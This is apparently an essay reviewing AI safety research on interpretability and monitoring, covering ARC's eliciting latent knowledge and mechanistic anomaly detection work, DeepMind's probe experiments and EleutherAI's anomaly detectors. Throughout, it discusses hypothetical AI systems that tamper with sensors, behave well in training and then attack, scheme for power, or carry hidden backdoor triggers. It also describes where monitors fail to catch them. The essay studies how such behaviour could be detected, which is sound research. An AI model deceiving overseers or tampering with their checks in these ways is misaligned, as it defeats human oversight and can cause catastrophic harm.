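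A more recent account by an ARC researcher, who says he does not speak for the organisation, is the clearest evidence that a hardness argument has shaped an interpretability plan. He writes that if someone could obfuscate a model's weights, standard analysis of the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case, and he gives this as a reason for ARC's plan to observe models during training. But ARC had already considered searching for explanations during training to reduce the computation needed, so the obfuscation argument probably strengthened the case for an existing idea. ARC also remained ambitious. The researcher describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, even if it had never done so in a test, and to train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

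### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Interpretability researchers often look for circuits, which are parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. In 2024 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied the computational complexity of finding them in multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. Even a network with 40 neurons has about a trillion subsets that might form a circuit.

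"The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability" proves that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable in the worst case, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. One is finding the smallest set of neurons that reproduces the network's answer. Many versions remain intractable even when some features of the network or the circuit are small, and several forms of approximation do not make them tractable.

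Adolfi and his coauthors also found more modest problems that are easy to solve. For example, a researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the network's answer to a particular input changes, and then put the last neuron back. The remaining circuit gives the original answer and contains at least one neuron that is necessary for it, but it may also contain many unnecessary neurons, so it might not be a very useful explanation.

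These hardness results are for the worst case, and practical circuit searches use shortcuts that need not find the smallest circuit. Satisfiability is also hard in the worst case, yet engineers routinely solve large satisfiability problems from chip design. Adolfi and his coauthors proposed drawing on this experience by translating some circuit problems into ones that already have good practical methods.

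No major interpretability group appears to have changed its plans because of the hardness results. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that Anthropic had found a small number of circuits by hand, expected models to contain millions, and was working on ways to automate the search. The hardness results do not rule out an automated search, because Anthropic needs useful circuits in its own models rather than the smallest circuit in every possible network. But they give researchers a reason to check whether such a search has missed important parts of a circuit.

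### Google DeepMind's experiments

Researchers at Google DeepMind lowered their aims for more practical reasons. They had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each item would correspond to a concept a person could recognise, such as "this text expresses doubt".

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders detected harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B better than linear probes did. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a network's activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. The team expected probes to do well on prompts like those used in training, but thought sparse autoencoders might do better on unfamiliar ones by picking out the relevant concepts.

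They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safety training. Some other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used one feature from the sparse autoencoder could not even fit the training examples. A detector that used about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probes on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

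The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the network's activity. These did worse than probes on the original activity, which suggests the autoencoders discarded relevant information. Another possible explanation for the autoencoders' poor results is that the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a single concept, so they had no such concept to find, while a probe could combine many signals. Under either explanation, sparse autoencoders worked less well than linear probes on this task.

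Sparse autoencoders did help the team notice that some of its harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also detect misleading correlations and poor-quality data. A success with a sparse autoencoder is weaker evidence for the technique if a simpler method could have produced the same result.

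Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, while keeping them as a tool. They said that their probing results alone would not have been enough to change direction. They also considered disappointing results from other groups and the shortage of practical tasks on which sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods. They explained the decision by describing unsuccessful tests and did not cite a theorem about what an efficient algorithm can find.

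### Nanda's case against high reliability

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, made a broader argument the same year in a personal capacity. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) accepted that behavioural tests are unreliable but thought people judged them by a stricter standard than interpretability. Many people, including Nanda in the past, had seen interpretability as a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards because they reasoned that a deceptive model could fake its outputs, but that faking its internal processes would be much harder.

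One of his reasons was that it is hard to prove a negative. Researchers who examine 99 per cent of a model and find no sign of deception may have missed it in the rest. They may also have misunderstood the part they examined, because concepts overlap inside networks and the tools for separating them introduce errors.

This is close to ARC's point that a lack of structure is hard to prove, but Nanda based his conclusion on the state of interpretability and its tools. More generally, he doubted that anyone could be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations. He suggested a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability, and did not think human researchers were on course to reach it.

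One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, where deception might be hidden. Another replied that existing explanations covered only about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. A further objection was that the supposedly understood part could still carry hidden information, for example in the exact strength of its signals. The proposal would work only with a much stricter standard for understanding a model.

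Nanda wanted researchers to keep working on interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, alongside methods such as reading a model's written reasoning and asking many copies of it questions to look for inconsistencies. He was also unsure what would happen if many capable AI systems worked on interpretability, and acknowledged that they might find a breakthrough.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective. Robert Wiblin, introducing the interview, said Nanda now thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead, for technical and practical reasons.

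By December 2025, Nanda's team had moved away from trying to understand models completely, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). It now favoured work that it could test on current models, using measurable tasks connected to particular safety problems. One of his examples was Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model detects that it is being evaluated, in which a simple method of adjusting the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex ones.

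In this example, as in the problem Christiano and Hubinger raised in 2019, a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. But DeepMind's team was no longer looking for a method to rule out every hidden condition. In October 2026 its new programme was less than a year old, so it was too early to judge whether the more limited aims had led to better safeguards.

### Why Anthropic kept a more ambitious goal

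Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was more hopeful because of interpretability's progress. He wanted a "brain scan" for AI that would be highly likely to find many kinds of problem, including deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. In 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

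His optimism came largely from recent experiments. Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features, or recognisable concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. It had also traced some of the steps a model took to reach its answers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then one of Austin.

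In another exercise, one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. This is encouraging evidence that the tools can help an investigation, but the exercise did not measure how often they would miss a flaw that investigators had not been told to expect.

Amodei acknowledged that much remained to be done, since he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If Claude 3 Sonnet contains that many, 30 million features would be about 3 per cent of them. He also worried that AI was advancing so quickly that researchers might not finish in time.

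Anthropic wants to find most, not all, of the problems in the models it trains, so Nanda's objection matters more to its goal than the worst-case hardness results do. The problems interpretability misses could be the most dangerous. A scan that finds 95 per cent of ordinary flaws would be very useful to a developer, but it would be much less informative about a model whose deception fell in the other 5 per cent.

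## Why did the Alignment Research Center turn to mechanistic anomaly detection?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted methods that work even in the worst case, so a scan that missed the most deceptive 5 per cent of models would not have met its standard. During 2022, ARC came to focus on mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that a model produced for a different internal reason than usual.

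Mechanistic anomaly detection grew out of an intuition about explanations. Informal arguments about how much computation was needed had helped ARC dismiss some alternatives, but ARC mainly waited until after adopting the approach to examine the complexity question whose answer could show that it fails.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu introduced the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. Its machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system runs it. The core of the system is a predictor of what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system searches many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to the owner.

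Some plans stop the robbers, while others leave a fake diamond on the pedestal or feed the camera a false picture, and the predicted video looks just as good either way. The predictor must account for the tampering to forecast the video correctly, so in some sense it has the information that the video is misleading. ELK is the problem of getting it to report this. Mark Xu told Filan in 2023 that the diamond always stands for a person who is happy, healthy and alive.

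The obvious first attempt is to add a reporter, a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People train the reporter on cases they understand, such as clumsy tampering by a weak AI, and hope that it stays honest in harder cases. But two different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. If a plan swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. They agree on every training case, so the training score can't be used to pick out the honest one.

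Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposed a training strategy, and a "breaker" described a possible world, however unlikely, in which the strategy would produce the wrong reporter.

One of the builder's ideas was to penalise reporters that contradict themselves. People believe that objects usually stay where they are, so a reporter's answers about the diamond at 7:05 and 7:06 should normally match. The breaker replied that a dishonest reporter could search for a false story that passes all the checks, and that this search might take little computation. Suppose the human's model of the world has size N and the predictor has size 10^12 × N. A dishonest reporter might only need an intermediate model of size 2N. Running that model a million times would take about 1/500,000 of the computation of one pass through the predictor. An honest reporter that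 had to work through the whole predictor would then be slower, so rewarding speed would favour the dishonest one. Christiano and colleagues admitted that this argument was "very far from watertight".

Christiano and colleagues were most excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator is consistent because the predictor already contains a coherent picture of the world, whereas a human simulator is consistent largely because it searches for a story that fits the observations. If researchers could trace these reasons, they might tell the reporters apart even when their answers match. But the group could not yet define what counts as a reason. Christiano gave about a 50 per cent chance that ELK has a worst-case solution, and a 25 per cent chance that major progress would change their picture of the problem within a year.

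In November 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* reported that over the previous year the group had moved to working "almost entirely" on mechanistic anomaly detection.

### What counts as a mechanistic anomaly

The November post drops the reporter and applies the question about reasons to the predictor itself. The predictor often forecasts that a diamond will appear on camera, which is a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels must form the right image, the views from several cameras must be consistent, and the image must stay the same from one moment to the next. In trusted cases, where nobody tampers with anything, the explanation is that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms.

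If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the image stays the same only because the robber built the fake to match. Even an atom-for-atom replica would look right for an unusual reason. ARC hoped to detect that unusual reason inside the predictor.

Its formal version has four parts:

- a function f, which combines the model with some property of its output, such as how safe the diamond will look;
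- a trusted dataset D, on which f varies around its average, E[f];
- a new input, x*;
- the difference f(x*) − E[f].

The monitor has to work out how much of this difference comes from the reasons that normally make f vary on D. Suppose f is the predicted probability that the diamond will appear on camera. It averages 0.60 on D and is 0.98 for a new plan, a difference of 0.38. If the usual reasons account for 0.36 of that 0.38, the forecast is ordinary. If they account for only 0.02, something new is responsible for the rest, and the monitor should flag the plan.

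Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but a model can process an unusual input in the usual way. In Xu's example, a model that has learned to add receives larger numbers than it was trained on. If it applies the same procedure to them, there is no mechanistic anomaly.

Looking for unusual activations inside the network is closer to what ARC wanted, but Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, gives two reasons it may not be enough. A simple detector gives equal weight to every direction of change in the activations, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. It may also miss an anomaly that depends on a combination of activations, such as the product of three. ARC therefore wanted to find the features that explain the model's good performance on D, and then check whether the same features predict its performance on x*.

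ARC also hoped the method would detect deceptive alignment. Filan and Xu discussed an AI whose training ends on day 40 and which plans to attack on day 50, checking every day whether that day has come. A full explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer holds. A monitor could flag this without having to predict what the AI was about to do.

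Developers could then shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. According to the November post, this may be inadequate if even a temporary shutdown would be disastrous, or if nobody can judge the flagged case correctly. Still, the approach became more attractive because it might address both sensor tampering and deception.

### Keeping every plausible set of reasons

A real model will probably have many reasons for predicting that the diamond will look safe, and nobody will know which of them involve tampering. ARC's test therefore relies on tampering being rare in the trusted data. In the simplest case, N separate reasons produce the prediction with probabilities p₁, …, p_N. Developers prepare D carefully enough to be confident that the bad reasons together account for less than a small fraction ε of the total.

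They then consider every set of reasons S that explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on D:

Σ p_k over the reasons in S ≥ (1 − ε) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

Any of these sets could be the complete list of good reasons. For a new input, the test calculates how much of the prediction each set explains and keeps the lowest figure. If one of the sets fails to explain the prediction, the developers assume that set is the complete list and reject the plan.

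For example, suppose the diamond looks safe in 90 per cent of the trusted cases because nobody tries to steal it, in 9.95 per cent because a locked door stops a robber, and in 0.05 per cent because of tampering that the developers overlooked. If ε is 0.1 per cent, a set can leave out tampering and still explain 99.95 per cent of the cases, but it cannot leave out the door. A new plan that relies on the door therefore passes, while one that relies on tampering fails because the set without tampering doesn't explain why the diamond looks safe.

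The test can also reject harmless plans. Suppose ε is one in a billion, but the prediction has a billion equally important reasons, perhaps different kinds of object permanence (the tendency of things to stay where they are). A set of reasons can then leave out any one of them and still meet the threshold. If the diamond looks safe on a new input because of object permanence type 79,927,168, the set without that type doesn't explain this, and the test treats the case like tampering. The same is true of every other type, so the test would reject every ordinary input that depended on just one of them.

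Lowering ε to one in ten billion would prevent these false alarms, since no set could then leave out any of the reasons. But the developers would have to be sure that tampering accounted for less than one ten-billionth of the behaviour on the trusted data. ARC considered the false alarms mild and manageable, and suggested instead asking the AI for a range of plans whose reasons occur about as often as they normally do.

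The test also depends on what counts as a reason. If individual cases could be kept or dropped freely, it would always be possible to choose a set of reasons that left out the case in question, and the test would reject everything. ARC wanted choosing reasons to be more like picking terms from a sum.

### Good plans that work in new ways

ARC was more concerned about plans that are safe but work in a new way. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, a clever defence against a robber is as unfamiliar as tampering with the camera, and the test may reject both. Filan gave Xu an extreme example in which the devil appears and the AI can keep the diamond only by beating him at chess, which it has never played.

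Xu's answer was that the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, but could be in the room for any reason. ARC hoped to make this distinction with two sensors, such as a camera and a scale under the diamond. Suppose the diamond is present in half of the training cases, and each sensor reports one in half of the cases. If their reports were independent, both sensors would report a diamond in 25 per cent of cases. But both report one in 50 per cent, because they are responding to the same diamond.

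The revised test is to find an explanation that covers at least, say, 99.9 per cent of the behaviour in training and also accounts for each sensor's reading on the new input, then check whether it must also account for both sensors reporting a diamond together. It must if a new defence has kept the diamond safe, because the diamond is the common cause that explained the sensors' agreement in training. It may not have to if someone has tampered with each sensor separately. Suppose each sensor malfunctions once in a thousand cases, independently of the other. Both malfunction together only once in a million, so an explanation can ignore that combination and still cover almost all of the training data.

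Xu described a version with five levers that each cost a dollar to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes one sensor report a diamond, and the fifth does the same to the other sensor. Tampering costs two dollars and the wall costs three, so a search for the cheapest plan that satisfies both sensors will return tampering. The revised test should reject that plan and accept the wall.

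Filan objected that if an AI is competent enough to fool both sensors, its intention to fool them is a common cause. Xu replied that an explanation should have to include how the particular action affected each sensor, which the intention alone would not cover. He admitted he found this part confusing. The objection seems serious, because ARC had no precise rule for how detailed an explanation had to be. ARC had mostly set the two-sensor idea aside until it had a better definition of explanation.

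### Heuristic arguments as explanations

Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed heuristic arguments, which a computer could check, in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). ARC later preferred heuristic explanations, which rest on the same idea, to formal proofs.

A heuristic estimator starts by assuming that quantities are independent. If it knows only the averages of A and B, it estimates the average of their product as

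E[AB] = E[A] × E[B]

A heuristic argument tells the estimator where the assumption of independence is wrong. If A and B tend to rise and fall together, the argument supplies their covariance, which measures how strongly they do so:

E[AB] = E[A] × E[B] + Cov(A, B)

For the two sensors, let A be 1 when the first reports a diamond and 0 when it does not, and let B be the same for the second. Their product is 1 only when both report a diamond. The first estimate of the product's average is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the true average is 0.5. The missing 0.25 is the covariance, which comes from the diamond. An argument that traces this covariance through the predictor's calculations explains why the sensors agree.

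For a neural network, the simplest estimator tracks only the average of each activation and assumes that the activations are independent. If a quantity averages zero, this estimator will wrongly estimate that its square also averages zero, when the true average is usually positive. A heuristic argument can correct the error by supplying the variance. Better estimators also track covariances and more complicated relationships.

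Because heuristic arguments don't have to be proofs, a selective argument can mislead the estimator. Suppose it has to estimate the sum of 1,000 values, each effectively a coin flip between 1 and −1. Its first estimate is zero. Someone looks up 100 values and reports only the 50 that equal 1, which raises the estimate to 50. Xu proposed giving the estimator everything the person saw during the search. The 50 values of −1 would then bring the estimate back to zero. He was not sure how well this would work in practice.

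ARC also conjectured that every surprising regularity has a reasonably short heuristic argument. It looked for counterexamples in mathematics, including Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A simple argument is enough when n is 4 or more, because such powers are so sparse that scattering them at random would probably produce few or no solutions. For cubes, the same reasoning predicts infinitely many solutions. The best heuristic argument Xu knew for why there are none was basically the full proof. He could not decide whether this supported ARC's conjecture, because solutions for cubes would be so rare that finding none was not very surprising.

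In late 2022, ARC devoted about a third of its research to heuristic arguments and another third to using them to detect anomalies. It was open to other definitions of explanation, such as the one behind Redwood Research's causal scrubbing method.

### Telling primes from impostors

Even a perfect definition of explanation would not help if no efficient method could tell which of two mechanisms had produced an output. ARC's "plan A" was the conjecture that an efficient method can always distinguish two mechanisms that are different enough. The hardest case ARC could find for this conjecture comes from testing whether a number is prime.

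The Fermat test for a number n picks a random smaller number a and divides aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes for every a, and almost all other numbers fail within a few tries. But Carmichael numbers, which are not prime, pass for every a.

The smallest of these is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. For any prime p, if a is not a multiple of p, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. So a² leaves 1 when divided by 3, a¹⁰ leaves 1 when divided by 11, and a¹⁶ leaves 1 when divided by 17. The exponents 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, which means that a⁵⁶⁰ leaves 1 in all three cases. Multiplying by a once more gives a⁵⁶¹, which therefore leaves the same remainder as a for each of the three primes, and so for 561 itself. (If a is a multiple of one of the primes, both remainders for that prime are zero.)

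Numbers can pass the Fermat test for primality through different mechanisms. A prime passes because it has no smaller factors other than 1, while 561 (3 × 11 × 17) passes because each of its prime factors happens to be one more than a divisor of 560.

The difference matters when someone searches for numbers that pass the Fermat test. Suppose an AI is asked to find a prime between 4 and 1,000 that is also a multiple of 3, and the developers define a prime as any number that passes the test. No such prime exists, but the AI could return 561, a multiple of 3 that passes. In the same way, a search for plans that make the diamond look safe may produce one that relies on tampering if real protection is hard to achieve.

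Fortunately, the Miller–Rabin test can tell the two mechanisms apart. It looks at what happens on the way to the final power. With a = 2 and n = 561, repeated squaring gives these remainders:

| Power of 2 | Remainder after division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2³⁵ | 263 |
| 2⁷⁰ | 166 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |

If 561 were prime, only the remainders 1 and 560, which is equivalent to −1, would give 1 when squared. But 67 squared is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 also gives 1. This proves that 561 is not prime.

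Prime numbers are therefore not a counterexample to the conjecture. Christiano worried that a training process might find the Fermat test without finding a better one. Mathematicians themselves had the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when they discovered efficient tests that reliably catch Carmichael numbers. The better tests are also somewhat more complicated, so they may be harder to learn.

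He wanted an automatic way to strengthen the Fermat test, using an instruction that takes fewer parameters to specify than the test itself. The instruction might, for example, give the parts of the test to randomise. He thought this was plausible, particularly for another test that replaces the number *a* with an algebraic expression. But doing this would be remarkable for a general method with no information about numbers.

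### Why Christiano put the odds at 20 per cent

Christiano guessed there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance that some formal version of the conjecture was both true and strong enough to rule out undetectable sensor tampering. He knew of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms could produce an output and no known efficient method could tell them apart. But he gave this limited weight because the conjecture covers every possible computation, including those in number theory and physics, and few claims that broad are true. The term "distinct mechanisms" was also vague, which made it hard for others to look for counterexamples.

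He also knew of calculations that depend on a hidden structure without revealing it. The Fermat test can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. A calculation on a table of numbers can establish that the members of two groups can be paired off without identifying the pairs. These examples weakened the intuition that a structure must be detectable if it affects the output.

ARC's researchers later proved a related result about deliberately disguised programs, showing that cryptography can hide a backdoor's trigger from every efficient defender. In 2022 the question was still open even for artificial cases. Christiano thought a 20 per cent chance was high enough to keep the conjecture a priority until he could rule it out.

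### What else would fail

If the conjecture is false and tampering is one of the exceptions, a better detector of anomalies will not be enough. Christiano thought that most other approaches to alignment would also be in trouble:

- Training a reporter would fail, even with perfect labels.
- Interpretability would fail, because no analysis could efficiently tell whether a plan looked good because of tampering.
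- Debate and amplification could end up relying on the same opaque predictor, as they could in Christiano's earlier argument for working on ELK.
- Research on how training shapes a model's values would face the same problem if the trained model used such a predictor to choose its actions.

All of this assumes that the most capable systems will work by searching for actions with good predicted results. If other designs are just as capable, developers might avoid the problem. Christiano also thought the problem might remain manageable for a long time, perhaps even with fairly superhuman systems. An obscure counterexample would matter a great deal to ARC because of its worst-case standard, but it would not show that ordinary camera tampering is undetectable.

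He considered several ways to proceed without the conjecture. Developers could add so many independent sensors that fooling all of them would be harder than doing the task. This would be easier if other AI systems helped design the sensors and investigate suspicious recordings. But he found it frightening to rely on a balance of power in which the most capable systems were always looking for ways to tamper and failed only because the defenders were stronger.

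Another option was to make sensors so robust that no plan could fool them by accident. Only a process that aimed at tampering could then produce a plan that fooled them, and that process might be easier to detect than the tampering itself. Christiano saw no convincing argument that it would be, since a system that finds successful plans might also be unable to tell real success from tampering.

He also considered checking whether a model understands what it predicts well enough to "know" that it is tampering. It would be very strange for a model to plan a complicated deception of human observers while barely knowing whether any humans were in the room. He wanted to rule this possibility out rather than dismiss it as not an alignment failure.

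### Did complexity arguments cause the turn?

The order of ARC's publications suggests that the distinguishability question did not cause the change. ARC described the search for reasons as its most exciting approach in December 2021, and by November 2022 it was working on little else. Christiano discussed in detail whether mechanisms can always be distinguished in December 2022, and he treated the question as a risk to a plan ARC had already chosen.

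The November post gives other reasons for the choice. ARC believed that an honest reporter is closely connected to the reasons for patterns in the training data. It was more confident of this than of mechanistic anomaly detection, and expected to stay interested in the connection even if the method proved unworkable. ARC also thought that a failure to find explanations would still be informative, because if finding them were the only remaining difficulty, ELK would have become a purely algorithmic problem, without the philosophical question of what it means for a model to know something.

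Complexity influenced the choice indirectly. In the 2021 report, ARC rejected several other training strategies because a dishonest reporter might need less computation than an honest one. These were informal arguments about possible worlds, but they were enough, by ARC's worst-case standard, to make it look elsewhere. ARC did not reject the search for reasons, partly because the idea was too vague for anyone to construct a clear counterexample, which is weak evidence in its favour.

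ARC chose mechanistic anomaly detection for its possible benefits, then used complexity theory to look for reasons it might fail. In OpenAI's debate experiments, by contrast, an argument about limited computation stopped work already under way. A counterexample to ARC's general conjectures would not necessarily have ended its project, because ARC planned to respond by searching for additional structure in the difference between good and bad actions.

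ARC's researchers did not choose the approach because they expected it to succeed. Xu told Filan in 2023 that the most likely outcome was getting nothing from it. He gave a one-in-seven chance that everything would work out roughly as planned within about five years.

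## What became of mechanistic anomaly detection?

By 2026 ARC had mostly set mechanistic anomaly detection aside, although it had neither made the method work nor proved that it couldn't. Researchers elsewhere had tested simple versions on language models. The results were good on some tasks and no better than chance on others.

### Experiments on quirky models

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained language models it called "quirky" to answer correctly when a question names Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. For example, a question might ask whether Bob thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. Bob's rule is sometimes right, so a supervisor who only looks for wrong answers will miss many of the cases where a model used it.

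The researchers first give a detector the model's internal activity on easy questions about Alice, which correspond to the trusted data in ARC's plan. The detector then scores harder questions about both characters, and should score Bob's higher. The researchers measure success by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

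EleutherAI's first detector had an average score of 0.95, but it could have reached this just by detecting whether the name Alice appeared. The group therefore switched to 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, and tested detectors on names absent from the trusted data. Scores fell on many question sets, sometimes sharply.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried a wide range of detectors on this harder version, using Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B.

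One of the simplest detectors measures how far a new set of activations lies from the average on trusted questions, allowing for how the activations normally vary together. If two activations nearly always rise and fall together, a question that makes one high and the other low will look unusual, even if each value is common on its own. Another kind of detector comes closer to testing why the model gave its answer, because it estimates how much the answer would change if part of the model's activity were replaced by an average.

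Most detectors learned only from the trusted questions. A few also saw the unlabeled test questions in advance and could look for ways in which these varied more than the trusted ones. That approach would suit a developer who collects suspicious cases and gradually improves a detector, but not one who has to catch the first serious failure.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of activations from the trusted average | 0.816 | 0.741 |
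| Comparison of activations with the most similar trusted examples | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Estimated effect of each part on the answer, compared in the same way | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations, with unlabelled test questions available | 0.936 | 0.791 |

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.85 can still miss most anomalies when false alarms must be rare. If the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal cases, it will catch only about a fifth of the anomalies.

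Scores also varied widely between tasks. On questions about squaring numbers, the average score across detectors was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.97 for Llama. On city populations it was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, although Llama had learned to treat the two characters differently. On a task about whether a text is positive or negative, neither model's average was above 0.53. The detectors also scored badly on Llama in three other tasks, but Llama had not properly learned Bob's rule in those, so there was little to detect.

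The detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when they would disagree, so they were not just picking up mistakes. This is encouraging for ARC's idea, but the detectors may have been responding to how the model sorts names into two groups rather than to the faulty rule itself.

Trying more detectors did not help much. Detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with correlations as high as 0.99. Detectors based on effects were somewhat more independent and sometimes did modestly better than chance where the others failed. However, simply combining the two kinds did not improve results.

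Results from other tests were also uneven. In an exploratory experiment by EleutherAI, a detector based on activations scored about 0.8 at spotting adversarial images given to an ordinary image classifier, but did no better than chance when the classifier was designed to resist such images. Johnston and colleagues also adapted a probe that Anthropic had used to catch "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. On Mistral it averaged 0.64, much worse than in Anthropic's setting.

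Johnston and colleagues concluded that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks". They thought that the methods might be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses would need better detectors and more realistic tests. Their models followed simple rules in response to simple triggers and did not try to hide anything.

These experiments did not test the full proposal Neyman described, which depends on first explaining the model's good performance. Nobody could produce such an explanation for a language model, so EleutherAI's researchers had to work with activations and rough estimates of their effects. Their results are evidence against relying on simple substitutes for an explanation.

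### Objections from a former ARC researcher

In 2025 ARC drew attention to a series of posts by David Matolcsi about obstacles in its plans. Matolcsi had worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed the plans would work. He put the chance of full success at about zero, while his former colleagues usually said 10 to 20 per cent.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that a network learns from its data. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words go together in its training text. Nothing inside the network explains how a man of that name became president, so an explanation of the network has to take the pattern as given. But it must not take "the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to" as given, because a deceptive model would produce that pattern too. Matolcsi did not know how ARC could separate the patterns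 an explanation may assume from those it must account for.

He also doubted that a search for explanations would focus on the right things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects the two. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better than one that listed them separately. But a search designed to favor such connections might use up its available compute rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything related to deception.

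Even with good explanations, Matolcsi expected a monitor to raise too many false alarms. His colleagues thought only outlandish events would cause them, such as a robber attacking the vault with a swarm of nanobots, but he suspected a slightly unfamiliar drill would be enough. Neither side could test this because nobody had a working algorithm.

ARC had an idea for telling new defences from tampering. A monitor could delete parts of an AI's plan and check whether the predicted camera pictures still matched. If the AI carries out only half of an honest defence, the diamond may disappear, but every camera will show it missing. Half of a plan to tamper with the cameras may leave one showing the diamond while another shows an empty pedestal.

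Matolcsi thought this check was clever but pointed out cases where it would fail. Suppose the robber tries to tamper with the cameras and the AI defends them. Carrying out only half of the defence would leave some cameras exposed, so the pictures would disagree and the monitor would reject a good plan. ARC had no solution to this case. The check might also miss an AI that hires people to do the tampering, because half of the steps needed to hire them might produce no tampering.

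Matolcsi's objection about deceptive models is perhaps the most serious. Xu had imagined an AI that checks the date every day and attacks when the check gives a new result, which the monitor would flag. Matolcsi replied that a scheming model always does whatever will help it gain power, so it attacks for the same reason that it behaved well in training. Whether the attack counts as an anomaly depends on how finely an explanation distinguishes between reasons, and ARC had no rule for how fine the distinctions should be.

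One ARC researcher agreed that false alarms were among the most important objections, but thought a formal way of explaining neural networks would probably be useful for something even if this application failed. The researcher had hoped to put off the problem of learned facts, but later conceded that no realistic use of the method could avoid it.

By 2026 ARC had a more ambitious reply. It now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to take only facts about the outside data as given. For example, it had once expected to take the value of a queen in chess as given. It now wants to work out how much losing a queen lowers a particular chess program's chances of winning by analysing the program and its opponent, and to do so more accurately than it could by playing out some games.

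ARC prefers the simplest facts about the data from which the model's performance follows. An example of a simple fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC expects the search to reject it as a starting point and look for simpler facts that explain it.

This makes the line much clearer, but it also gives ARC more to explain. ARC accepts that its agenda now looks more ambitious. The reply mainly concerns how to find explanations, and it does not resolve Matolcsi's doubts about whether a monitor could use them to tell a new defence from tampering, or a betrayal from ordinary behaviour.

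### The matching sampling principle

ARC had meanwhile reorganised its research around a more concrete goal. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes this goal as understanding a network well enough to predict its average output better than random tests can.

Random tests are a poor way to measure very rare failures. Suppose developers have a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless, and want to train the model until it almost never causes a catastrophe. If a catastrophe occurs only once in 10^18 uses, they would need about 10^18 tests to see one. But suppose an output is catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, and each holds one time in a million. If analyzing the network shows that the conditions are independent, they can estimate each probability separately, with about three million tests in total, and multiply the results to get 10^−18.

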